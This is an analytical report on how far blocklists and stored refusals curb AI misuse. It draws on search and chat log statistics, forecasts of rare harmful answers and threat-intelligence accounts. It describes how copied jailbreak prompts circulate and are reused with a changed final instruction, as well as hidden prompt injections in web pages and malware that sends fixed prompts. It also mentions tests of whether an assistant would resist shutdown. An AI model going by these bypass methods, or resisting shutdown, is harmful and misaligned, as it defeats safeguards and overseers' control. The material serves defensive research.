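In the worked example, cached refusals can prevent most of the harm when users repeat the same text. Suppose every user resends a request up to five times without changing it and stops at the first answer, and the refusal rates apply independently to each try. The total harm rises from 0.240 to 0.843. A list of head requests removes only 6% of this. A cache that stores every refusal, including those in the tail, cuts the harm by at least 72%, to 0.240 or less, because only the first try reaches the model.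 If the users sent five rewordings instead, each with the same chance of success, the cache would lose nearly all of this gain.

### Forecasting harmful answers that tests miss

The chance that a model will give a harmful answer is hardest to measure when it is small. If a model gives one harmful answer per million requests, a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly find none, but a service that handles billions of requests will produce thousands. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests in which none occur.

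Their method starts from the elicitation probability of a request, the chance that a randomly sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse two requests ten times each even though their elicitation probabilities are one in 1,000 and one in a billion. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. In a test of 1,000 requests, the highest elicitation probability should be near Q(1,000).

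Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to a larger number of requests, and convert the result back into a probability. In effect, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

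For example, suppose an operator estimates from a test that Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two thirds again, it falls to 2.67 and then 1.78, so Q(10,000) is about 0.2% and Q(100,000) about 1.7%. Among 100,000 requests, the operator can expect at least one that gets a harmful answer about once in sixty tries, although the worst request in the test got one only once in 10,000 tries.

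The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random quantities. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that largest value approaches one of three types, and the method assumes the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues justify this choice by analogy with how model performance improves during training, so the main evidence for it is the accuracy of the forecasts.

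They forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among n requests, the share of requests above a chosen threshold, and the aggregate risk. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply when each request gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

This is the repeat-attempt formula with a different probability for each request. The result can come close to 100% even if every probability is low.

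For the misuse tests, a model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. For aggregate risk, they forecast results for up to 500,000 by drawing some requests more than once. They also tested misaligned actions, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an assistant and multiple-choice questions on matters such as whether it would resist a shutdown. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a log-normal curve to all the test requests instead of only the top ten.

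| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Misuse: share of requests above a threshold | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 requests | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.67 is a factor of nearly 50, which is large, though these probabilities span many powers of ten. The Gumbel forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten in 72% of the misuse cases overall, and in 86% of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because a developer may rely on them when deciding to release a model.

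Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the key fact, which takes a single pass through the model. This misses the many other ways a model can word the same instructions. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies per request and searched them for a keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set of requests, the forecast was above 50% three times out of four.

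Angell and colleagues avoid the fixed sentence. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful replies become common, sample from this altered version, and then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst of the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could fall on both sides, which makes prediction easier than it would be for requests on new subjects. The method requires access to the model's weights.

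In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of rare events using only the model's replies. They break each event into stages, so a one-in-1,000 event might become three stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. So far they have applied the method to overlong and repetitive replies, on artificial prompts, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

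Jones and colleagues assume in all their forecasts that the test requests come from the same distribution as later ones, and that users do not adapt to the model. The forecasts also depend heavily on the ten highest scores in the test. The researchers checked them over at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast for billions of requests extrapolates well beyond the evidence.

If the forecasts hold, an operator can learn roughly how many dangerous requests to expect and how often the worst will succeed, but not what any of them will say, which a blocklist needs. The riskiest of 100,000 requests has only a 1% chance of being among the 1,000 in a random test, so a blocklist of all the test requests would probably miss it. The operator could still use the forecast to strengthen a classifier or delay a launch.

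### Casual and determined users

Defenders of blocklists can answer that most people who ask for something harmful are not determined, so an obstacle that makes them give up prevents misuse even if a patient user can get round it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models this idea mathematically for novices who attempt large-scale harm. The model combines how much time they are willing to spend with their chance of success after a given amount of time. Safeguards take time to evade, which delays success, and some people give up first. The model calculates risk by multiplying the expected number of attempts, the average chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

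A blocklist can prevent most of the harmful answers it targets even if most determined users get around it. Suppose a list blocks requests from 100 people who would otherwise each get a harmful answer. Ninety are casual users, 10% of whom find another way to get the answer, and ten are determined users, 90% of whom do. The list prevents 82 of the 100 answers, 81 of them to casual users.

A determined user may do far more harm with the answer than a casual user. If each determined user does twenty times as much, the list prevents only 35% of the harm, and at a hundred times as much it prevents 17%. The rewording rate that matters is therefore how often people who would do serious damage reword a blocked request, which an average over all blocked users can hide. Finding out who rewords and who gives up requires separate evidence.

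A casual user who gives up after a stored refusal would probably also give up after a refusal from the model. In the worked example, the model already refuses 98% of head requests, so the list can deter only the users behind the other 2%. Even if all of them gave up, the remaining harm would fall by no more than 4%. Deterring casual users is therefore a good reason to have refusals, but a much weaker reason to store them. The case for storing them is somewhat stronger if many casual users simply press "retry", because a stored refusal blocks every attempt, while a model whose answers vary might eventually comply.

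Rewording a request takes seconds, while the attempts that Clymer and colleagues model last at least two weeks. A list that adds only a few seconds per request would hardly change anyone's chance of success. It might add more time if repeated matches led to a suspended account, since suspensions and bans are among the safeguards in their example. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and concede that such an argument is hard to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm. One determined user may be enough when the request concerns a weapon that could kill thousands, whereas for forged doctor's notes, the ninety people who give up may matter more than the ten who do not.

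## What search and chat logs show about repeated requests

The estimates so far use assumed exponents and a log of twenty invented requests. Real logs exist for several search engines and a few free chatbots. The search logs are old, but they are large and their short texts are easy to count. The chat logs are closer to the traffic of an AI service, but programs appear to have sent much of what they contain.

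### Search logs from 1999 to 2006

In 2006, AOL released three months of its users' searches, but soon withdrew them after heavy criticism. *Caching in Search*, a blog post by someone who worked on search at eBay, counts just over 36 million queries in the log, about 10 million of them distinct. The most popular was "google", with 0.9% of the total, followed by "ebay" and "yahoo" with 0.4% each. The table compares the post's figures with the shares Zipf's law predicts for ten million distinct queries and an exponent of 0.79.

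| Most frequent queries | Share of AOL's log | Zipf's law, s = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 6% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 21% |
| 100,000 | 34% | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 58% | 60% |

We can estimate the exponent s from the second column. From 100 queries to a million, the share grows by a factor of 58/6, or 9.7, over four tenfold steps. When s is below 1 and the lists are long, each tenfold step multiplies coverage by roughly 10^(1−s), so 10^(4(1−s)) = 9.7 and s is about 0.75. This shortcut is inaccurate for short lists, and the full sums fit better with s near 0.79. With that value, the millionth query would appear 4.8 times in three months, and the post reports five. Both estimates of s fall within the range of 0.59 to 0.86 that Gan and Suel cite for searches.

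With an exponent like this, coverage grows slowly as a list gets longer. A list of 10,000 entries, the limit on Amazon's and Microsoft's products, would match a fifth of AOL's traffic. Matching a little over half would take a million entries.

These shares are in-sample, because the same log supplied both the list entries and the traffic. For lists of up to a million entries, the error from counts that were high by chance should be small, since even the last entry occurred about five times. Changes in what people search for could cause a larger error, and the post doesn't test for that. The total of 36 million is also doubtful. Gan and Suel used 17.7 million queries from AOL's log, so the larger number may include records such as requests for a second page of results, which would make AOL's users look more repetitive than they were.

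*Locality in Search Engine Queries and Its Implications for Caching* (Xie and O'Hallaron, 2002) gives more detail on two earlier logs, from the search engines Excite and Vivisimo. Its main counts exclude requests for further result pages. The next table compares these logs with AOL's and the Yahoo log that Cambazoglu and colleagues used. The share of repeats, 1 − D/n, is the largest share of requests that exact matching can cover when the store starts empty.

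| Search engine | Period | Queries | Repeats of an earlier query | Singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excite | 8 hours in December 1999 | 1.92 million | 43% | 45% |
| Vivisimo | 35 days in early 2001 | 110,881 | 32% | 53% |
| AOL | 3 months in 2006 | 36 million | about 72% | not given |
| Yahoo | 9 days | 130.3 million | 50% | 38% |

The singleton shares for Excite and Vivisimo follow from the paper's counts of distinct and repeated queries. Vivisimo had launched only weeks before and had about 20,000 users, so its log mostly records early adopters' searches. Excite's log covers more than half a million users in a single working day.

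Xie and O'Hallaron also found that 71% of repeats on Vivisimo and 37% on Excite came from a user who had already sent the same query. (A "user" here is an internet address, which several people may share.) Only about 9% of all Vivisimo queries and 27% of all Excite queries therefore repeated a query that only other users had sent before. On Excite, 99% of the queries with at least ten repeats came from more than one user, compared with 55% of those with fewer repeats.

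A stored refusal would affect the two kinds of repeat differently. A second user who sends a popular request doesn't know that the first user was refused, so one list entry can catch the same request many times. People who repeat their own searches usually want the same results as before, so a refusal would leave them no reason to repeat the search.

Longer queries were less likely to come from more than one user. On Excite, 19% of distinct single-word queries did, compared with 11% of those with several words. Repeated single-word queries occurred about seven times on average, and repeated longer ones fewer than four times. Even the longer queries were very short compared with chat messages, as the average Excite query had 2.63 words.

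Queries sent by programs distorted even these early logs. One Excite "user" sent 130,220 queries in eight hours, nearly 7% of the log. Xie and O'Hallaron suspected it was another search engine passing on its visitors' searches, and they excluded the heaviest users from their vocabulary analysis.

In practice, search engine result caches reach hit rates of at most 50% to 70%, however large they are. Skobeltsyn (2008) attributes this limit to the large fraction of singleton queries, those that occur only once. *Caching in Search* similarly estimates that about a third of queries still need a fresh computation.

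Single words recur more than whole queries. *The impact of caching on search engines* (Silvestri, 2007) used a year-long log to compare two things a search engine can keep in memory, answers to whole queries and posting lists, which record the pages that contain a given word. Caching posting lists gave higher hit rates. For the same reason, word blocklists match more requests than lists of sentences do. The study also found that the distribution of queries changed only slowly over the year, which makes a fixed list easier to maintain.

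### Google's 15% of new queries

The best-known figure on repetition comes from Google, which says that 15% of the queries it sees each day are new. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022), the figure was 25% in 2007 and 15% in 2013, and Google confirmed the lower number in 2017, 2018 and 2022. The figure came up again in 2025 at a Google event in New York. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports that Google's John Mueller was surprised it still held, because he expected people to have made most possible searches by now. He had also thought that AI might raise it a little, but each new calculation gave about 15%.

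This is the share of queries that are new to Google, not the share that are singletons, so it can't be compared directly with Yahoo's 38%. If only one person searches today for an obscure surname that somebody else looked up in 2011, the query is a singleton in today's log but isn't new. Conversely, the title of an album announced this morning is a new query, but it won't be a singleton if a million people have searched for it by the evening.

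The singleton share also depends on the length of the log, as the table of search engines shows, whereas Google compares each day's queries with its entire history. If the 15% figure is accurate, a store of every query ever sent to Google could match 85% of the next day's traffic by exact comparison. No company that sells an AI assistant has a list of harmful requests drawn from a comparable history.

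If people drew their searches from a fixed pool, the share of new ones should keep falling as the history grows. At the rate estimated from Yahoo's log, a history ten times as long would cut the share of new queries by more than 40%. But the share of new queries at Google fell between 2007 and 2013 and then stayed the same for twelve years. Mueller's explanation was that things keep changing. If that is right, some of the growth in distinct requests comes from events rather than from people rewording old questions, so even a very long list would need constant additions.

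SparkToro's *New Research* (2024) examined Google searches using browsing records from about 130,000 US devices. If a device repeated a search within 24 hours, the data supplier counted it only once. In September 2024, the one month for which SparkToro had every query, the panel used 1.05 million different terms. Of these, 59% occurred once, but they made up only 2.2% of the searches. SparkToro concluded that rare queries can't explain the 15% of searches that Google says are new, and that these must come from other sources, such as new albums, video games and natural disasters that many people look up at once.

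If the 612,981 terms searched only once are 2.2% of the panel's volume, the panel made about 28 million searches that month. A search that nobody has ever sent to Google can't already be in the panel's records, so each one adds a term to the list. If 15% of individual searches were new in that sense, and the panel were typical, the list would have at least four million terms, but it has about a million.

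So either Google counts every search for a query as new on the day the query first appears, or the panel's records leave out or merge many rare queries. The first explanation fits SparkToro's examples. It would also be better for blocklists, because a list that staff update within minutes would miss the first search for a new phrase but could catch many later ones. The second explanation is also plausible, since a singleton share of 2.2% is far below the share in any of the older logs. Google's public statements don't show which explanation is correct.

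SparkToro's main set of 332 million searches, from January 2023 to September 2024, contains only terms that the panel searched at least 100 times. The top 10,000 terms account for 46% of searches in that set, and the top 148 for almost 15%. Search Engine Land's *Surprising data* (2024) reported the 148-term share as 15% of all Google searches. But SparkToro estimates about 121 searches per person per month in the restricted set and around 200 with the rare terms included, so the restricted set holds only about 60% of the total. On that basis, the 148 terms account for roughly 9% of all searches and the top 10,000 for roughly 28%, compared with 20% for AOL.

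Many of the most popular search terms are the names of websites, such as YouTube, Gmail and Amazon, which people type to reach those sites. A chat assistant gets little traffic of that kind. For this reason alone, search logs probably overstate the share of chat traffic that the most common requests make up.

### Templates in the chat logs

Most of what researchers know about repetition in chat comes from two public collections. WildChat contains conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to OpenAI's models. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations that about 210,000 users had with 25 models on a free website between April and August 2023. Researchers usually count repeats in these logs to remove them before training or testing a model, so their criteria vary.

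| Log | Criterion for a repeat | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 13,197 WildChat requests | identical text | 5.8% |
| 13,197 WildChat requests | nearly identical text | 31.3% |
| 3.2 million WildChat conversations | identical conversation | 10.3% |
| 1.02 million English WildChat conversations | contains a frequently repeated run of seven words | 76% |
| 777,000 English LMSYS conversations | first message occurs more than three times or follows a template | 62% |

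The share of requests that count as repeats ranges from 6% to 76%, depending on the criterion. The first two rows come from *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). An exact blocklist depends on the kind of repeat in the first row, whose 5.8% share is well below any in the search logs. But the sample is small, and adding more requests from the same log would turn up more repeats, as it does in search, so 5.8% is a low estimate for a busy service.

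For the second row, the study breaks each request into overlapping runs of three words and calculates the Jaccard similarity of each pair of requests. This is the number of runs the two requests share divided by the number of distinct runs that appear in either. The study counts two requests as near-duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.9. The question about the neighbour's front door has eleven words and so nine runs. Changing "front" to "back" alters three of them, which leaves six shared runs out of twelve, or a similarity of 0.5. Two requests that differ by one word in the middle reach 0.9 only if each has at least 59 words.

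The study uses a fast approximation that will match some less similar pairs, but most of the 31% must still be long texts that differ in a few places. The study calls them semantic near-duplicates, but its method compares only words and would miss nearly all the rewordings that a semantic cache is supposed to recognise.

Long texts with small differences are typical of programs that fill in a template. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trained models to imitate human users, found one template in 81,196 WildChat conversations. Removing all near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces huge spikes in the later part of the larger collection, WildChat-4.8M, to many requests with identical templates for tasks such as translation or picking out names in a text. The study uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this traffic.

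The 76% figure comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). The researchers first removed exact duplicate conversations, which reduced WildChat-4.8M from 3,199,860 conversations to 2,869,082. They then dropped conversations that overlapped with an earlier release or were not in English, leaving 1,016,665. A filter for frequently repeated seven-word sequences removed 76% of those, leaving 247,830. The paper takes this as a sign that users often repeat queries. Given what *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found in the same collection, a good part of the repetition more likely came from a few people using scripts.

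Repeated templates can mislead someone building a blocklist, because blocking a template is useful only where the fixed part is itself the problem, as in a shared text for getting past a model's training. If a program sends "Translate the following text into French" with 50,000 different texts, the instruction is harmless, and anything harmful would be in the part that changes. An entry for the instruction would block all 50,000 requests, and entries for the full requests would almost never match again.

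Cleaning the logs creates the opposite problem. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) assumes that any first message occurring more than three times in LMSYS-Chat-1M is automated, and removes it. One such message, "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt", occurred almost 1,000 times and may well have come from a script or been copied from somewhere. But the same rule would also delete a simple question that 500 people had typed independently, which is the sort of request a blocklist handles best. The most common requests are hard to measure because programs inflate their counts in the raw logs and cleaning removes almost all of them.

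*Flipping the Dialogue* removed templates from the WildChat conversations, then split them by user so that nobody appeared in both the training and the test set. The opening messages in the two sets had a 4.19% overlap in seven-word runs. This suggests that different people seldom type the same longer phrases, though the researchers had already removed the most repetitive material. The measure misses the short requests that people are most likely to share, because a request of six words or fewer, such as "tell me a joke", contains no seven-word run.

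*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) comes closer to the comparison an operator would want. It measures how many of one month's requests on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare different models' answers, also occur in another month, both word for word and by embedding similarity. The paper describes repetition as generally high within a month and substantial between months. However, people visit the site to test models, and many presumably put the same favourite riddle to every new one.

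In *TweakLLM*, Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025) also split logs in two, storing the first half of LMSYS-Chat-1M and of WildChat and looking up the second half. They match requests by similarity, though, and consider hits safe only when the requests match almost exactly or follow a heavily used template.

Nobody seems to have published a clean count of how often ordinary people send a chat assistant a request that someone else has already sent in the same words. Producing one would require user identities and dates as well as text, and a way to separate people from programs without deleting popular requests. WildChat records a scrambled version of each user's internet address, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* warns that results for individual users need caution. The companies that run the large assistants have much better data.

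Much of this work also leaves out the requests that a blocklist is meant to catch. The public WildChat-4.8M excludes 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the full collection, which were removed before the research on user simulators began. Cheema and colleagues dropped LMSYS conversations that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged. These results therefore describe repetition in mostly harmless traffic, and harmful requests could be more or less repetitive.

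### Longer requests and earlier messages

Mohan (2026) reports in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* that the average query in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, is three times as long as in ordinary Google search. More than one US search in six uses voice or images, which an exact text list can't match directly. If the pattern from Excite and Vivisimo holds, longer queries should recur less often across users because there are more ways to phrase them.

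Mueller's remark that AI had not raised the share of new queries may be only weak evidence against this. He made it in 2025, the year AI Mode launched in the United States, and Google says that queries in AI Mode have more than doubled every quarter since. His figure also covers all Google searches, so common ones like "YouTube" or "weather" could hide a large change in the longer queries.

Studies of chat logs often count only the first message of a conversation, as *Flipping the Dialogue*, *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* and TweakLLM do in at least some of their counts. This is reasonable for training data but leaves out the user's later messages. Follow-ups such as "continue" or "make it shorter" must be among the most frequent texts an assistant receives, so including them would raise the share of repeats. Counting them would not help prevent misuse, because a blocklist or cache has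 to match a follow-up together with the earlier messages, and long conversations are even less likely to recur than long requests.

### Popularity figures without a log behind them

Papers on caching for AI systems often give figures for repeated requests without a good count to support them. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states that requests about code and documentation follow Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1.2, and that the top 10% of queries account for 45% of the traffic. These two statements contradict each other for any sizeable set of queries. With an exponent of 1.2, the top 10% would account for 83% of the traffic in a set of a thousand different queries, and 96% in a set of a million.

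| Different queries | Share of the top 10%, if s = 1.2 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 41% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 96% |

Only a set of between ten and twenty queries would give 45%. For a million queries, that share requires an exponent (s) of about 0.65. With a billion possible requests, an operator's list of 10,000 covers 87% of the traffic if s = 1.2 but less than 2% if s = 0.65.

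Neither number seems to come from measurements of AI traffic. For the exponent, Wang and colleagues cite a 1999 study of web pages by Breslau and colleagues and a 2006 paper on generating queries to test databases. Both are older than any chatbot log, and the first is about pages people fetched, not text they wrote. The paper also lists hit rates for what it calls a representative production workload, including 55% for code generation, 12% for conversation and 6% for medical queries. It doesn't name the service, give a date or describe how the data was collected. Wang and colleagues do say some of their projected savings still need testing on real workloads. Code requests plausibly recur more than conversation, but the figures can't support an estimate of coverage.

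In *Continuous Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, Atalar, Liu and colleagues (2026) openly assume how often requests repeat. One test takes 2,500 real questions from each of two collections, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and draws from these 5,000 according to a heavy-tailed popularity distribution of the researchers' own, in bursts that alternate between the collections. The other test starts from 50 prompts, picks among them with equal probability and adds random noise to the embeddings. This is a fair way to compare caching algorithms under identical conditions. But the skew is an input to the experiment, so a good result doesn't show whether real requests are skewed in that way.

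The same paper motivates its work by citing Gill and colleagues for the claim that more than 30% of LLM queries are semantically similar. But Gill and colleagues compared each user's queries only with that user's own earlier ones. Twenty ChatGPT users ran a script on their own computers, which examined over 27,000 queries from an average of 332 days of use and skipped very long ones. On average, 31% of a participant's queries were highly similar to at least one earlier query. The result supports their on-device cache, but operators can't use it to estimate how often a refusal stored for one user would match another user's request.

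## How often harmful requests repeat

The logs described so far record mostly harmless requests, and nobody seems to have published a count of how often harmful ones recur in the same words. Researchers have measured the share of the public chat logs that automatic detectors flag, and how often people paste in a few well-known prompts meant to get round a model's training. Google and OpenAI also describe what some of the offenders they identified asked for.

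### Flagged messages in public chat logs

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two toxicity detectors on the first million conversations in *WildChat*, which date from April 2023 to May 2024. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages as toxic, and the open-source classifier Detoxify flagged 8.12%. At least one of the two flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers checked messages that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each detector misses many toxic messages.

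The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many toxic messages both detectors missed. OpenAI's tool flagged 46% of the messages that Detoxify flagged (3.73/8.12). If it also caught 46% of all toxic messages, the true share of toxic messages would be about 13%. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, from how many tagged fish they catch again. This estimate assumes that the detectors miss messages independently and never flag a harmless one. In practice, they probably miss many of the same messages, which would make the true share higher, and some of their flags are false alarms, which would make it lower.

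*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) reports that OpenAI's tool flagged at least one message in 5% of conversations in the other large collection, and that it may have missed many more. Zhao and colleagues also ran the tool on 1,000 examples from that collection, where it flagged 3.08% of users' messages, about half the rate in WildChat. The rate was 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to publish.

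These rates clearly depend on who uses the service. WildChat's site required no account, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that this attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid writing elsewhere. Users of the LMSYS site came to test models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that they tended to start with adversarial and explicit requests. Neither site's rate can be used as the rate for a commercial assistant.

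Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the WildChat users' messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, partly because of the categories the detectors use. Zhao and colleagues list five for OpenAI's tool (harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence), while Detoxify's include insults, obscenity and threats. Neither tool has a category for fraud, burglary or malware. The flagged share therefore mainly measures explicit writing, and it could be low even in a log full of requests for help with crime.

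*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) looked for a subject the detectors don't cover. It found 14,727 requests about security or privacy in the larger WildChat collection, under 1% of the 1.7 million distinct messages left after cleaning. Many of the requests may be harmless. The cleaning removed duplicates, messages longer than 7,000 characters and messages that began with familiar attempts to get round a model's training. These steps make sense for studying what people ask about security, but they discard the evidence on repetition. The public release of the larger collection also leaves out toxic conversations, so outsiders can't use it to count repeats among them.

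### Copied bypass prompts

A bypass prompt, or jailbreak, is text that people send with or before a request to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. People post these prompts online for others to copy, so they are the harmful requests most likely to recur word for word. Zhao and colleagues counted uses of the seven most prominent bypass prompts in WildChat, treating each internet address as one user.

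| Bypass prompt, by number of uses | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Replies flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| 2nd | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| 3rd | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| 4th | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 5th | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| 6th | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| 7th | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |
| All seven | 9,845 | | | 52% |

Seven list entries would have matched nearly 10,000 messages. The detectors flagged about 276,000 user messages in the same log, so those matches make up at most 3.6% of the flagged messages. Blocking the first message of a conversation may also prevent the messages that follow. If each matched message opened a conversation of average length and every message in it was toxic, the seven entries would have stopped about 9% of the flagged messages.

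The models behind WildChat gave a toxic reply about half the time, whereas the model in the earlier worked example refused 98% of the most common harmful requests. Blocking the seven texts would have prevented roughly 5,100 toxic replies, though most of them were probably sexual writing. The text with the most users had by far the lowest success rate, perhaps because it was the best known and OpenAI had trained its models against it. All these figures come from old versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

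Users sent the most-used text 18.5 times each on average, so a cached refusal could be reused often if the whole message stayed the same. If the model declined the text 38% of the time, the cache would have a refusal to store within about three uses. But people add their own request at the end, so a cache that compares whole messages exactly would miss the repeats. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) reports that government-backed hackers pasted public bypass prompts into Google's assistant Gemini and varied only the final instruction. A blocklist that searches for a distinctive sentence would still match these messages.

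Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, measured how such texts circulate. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were bypass prompts, from 803 accounts. Most accounts (632) shared only one, but 28 kept revising and posting them for more than 100 days. The average bypass prompt was 555 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), or more than 2,000 characters. A prompt that long would not fit into a single entry on any of the Amazon or Microsoft lists, so an operator would have to store an extract.

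Many of the 1,405 texts are edited copies of one another. The researchers compared them by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and found 131 clusters of similar texts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine texts. On average, these small clusters appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The large clusters averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. The longest-lived lasted 280 days.

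A lifetime here runs from the first posting to the last, so it doesn't show how long people kept using a text. Several large clusters were still getting new versions when the collection ended in December 2023, so a longer study would have recorded longer lifetimes for them. An operator who adds a blocklist entry within a day or two of the first posting would cover most of even a 42-day lifetime. The clusters that last longest also change the most, as people post new variants, so their entries need the most updating.

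Operators may get some warning, because bypass prompts reached websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One cluster took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because its creators had asked others not to post it publicly. By November 2023, OpenAI seemed to have added a safeguard, since 71% of the tested bypass prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time against its new model, but lightly reworded copies still got through.

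People also hide instructions in web pages for AI systems to read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) finds that many of these instructions differ by only a few words, and groups them into templates when their main words overlap by more than 75%. One website operator can put the same text on many pages, so counting pages can overstate how many people do this. Similarly, the 3,903 uses in WildChat came from only 211 users.

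### What identified offenders asked for

For its 2025 study, Google examined what certain government-backed hacking groups and propaganda operations had asked Gemini. Its analysts already tracked them through technical signals, so the study started from known users, whereas detectors start from the text of a message. The hackers came from more than 20 countries. They mostly wanted help with code, research on published software flaws, technical explanations, translations and background on likely targets. Google compared the Chinese groups' use to that of an IT administrator trying to save time.

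Google found only a "handful" of cases in which offenders copied public bypass prompts, and says that all of them failed. Some offenders reworded a request or sent it again several times, also without success. One group tried a second public bypass prompt, was refused again and gave up on the session. A blocklist would have prevented nothing in these cases. Compared with the thousands of copies in WildChat, this suggests that casual users paste public prompts more often than professionals do. The comparison is loose, since the services differ and Google doesn't give a total number of cases.

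Many of the offenders' other requests were specific to their targets. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes people who asked for the staff hierarchy of particular departments in large companies, and one who asked for the exact make and model of a certain person's computer. Such requests are useless to anyone with a different target, so they are unlikely to recur. Requests for help with code errors are just as specific, because people usually paste in their own program.

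Some offenders do repeat themselves. The hacking group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to work through published vulnerabilities one by one. The repeated part of these prompts was probably harmless, as with the translation templates in the chat logs.

Malware can also send the same text repeatedly. Google describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends Gemini a fixed prompt written into its code, along with a description of what is on the screen, and uses the reply to operate the phone. Another program, HONESTCUE, uses Gemini to write parts of its code while it runs. The Japanese trade site @IT explains in *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026) that HONESTCUE's fixed prompt is harmless in itself and so tends to get past security systems.

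A blocklist may have an advantage here over an input classifier, which would probably let a harmless-looking text through. Once analysts have found the fixed prompt in the malware, an operator can add it to the list. If the prompt is long and distinctive, hardly anyone else will send it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY, but the malware can receive new access keys remotely. A list entry would still match after the keys changed, until the malware's developers released a version with different wording. HONESTCUE seems to be an experiment by a small group, so such cases may be rare for now.

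OpenAI's cases involve more fraud and propaganda. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers seven named operations, including two scams and four covert influence campaigns. According to a caption in Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), six X accounts in one of these operations posted tweets that matched a batch of comments written with ChatGPT. A single request can produce a whole batch, so repetition in the posts doesn't imply that the requests were repeated.

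Offenders also divide their work between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. One company's list can cover only part of such an operation, and the operators already know of other services to use if it blocks them.

Both companies choose which cases to publish. An earlier OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), describes ten cases. A company is more likely to write up a spy ring than a routine request for a fake doctor's note, so published cases probably make misuse look more varied and elaborate than it is. They also leave out offenders who weren't caught. The reports show that unusual, target-specific requests exist, but not what share of misuse they make up.

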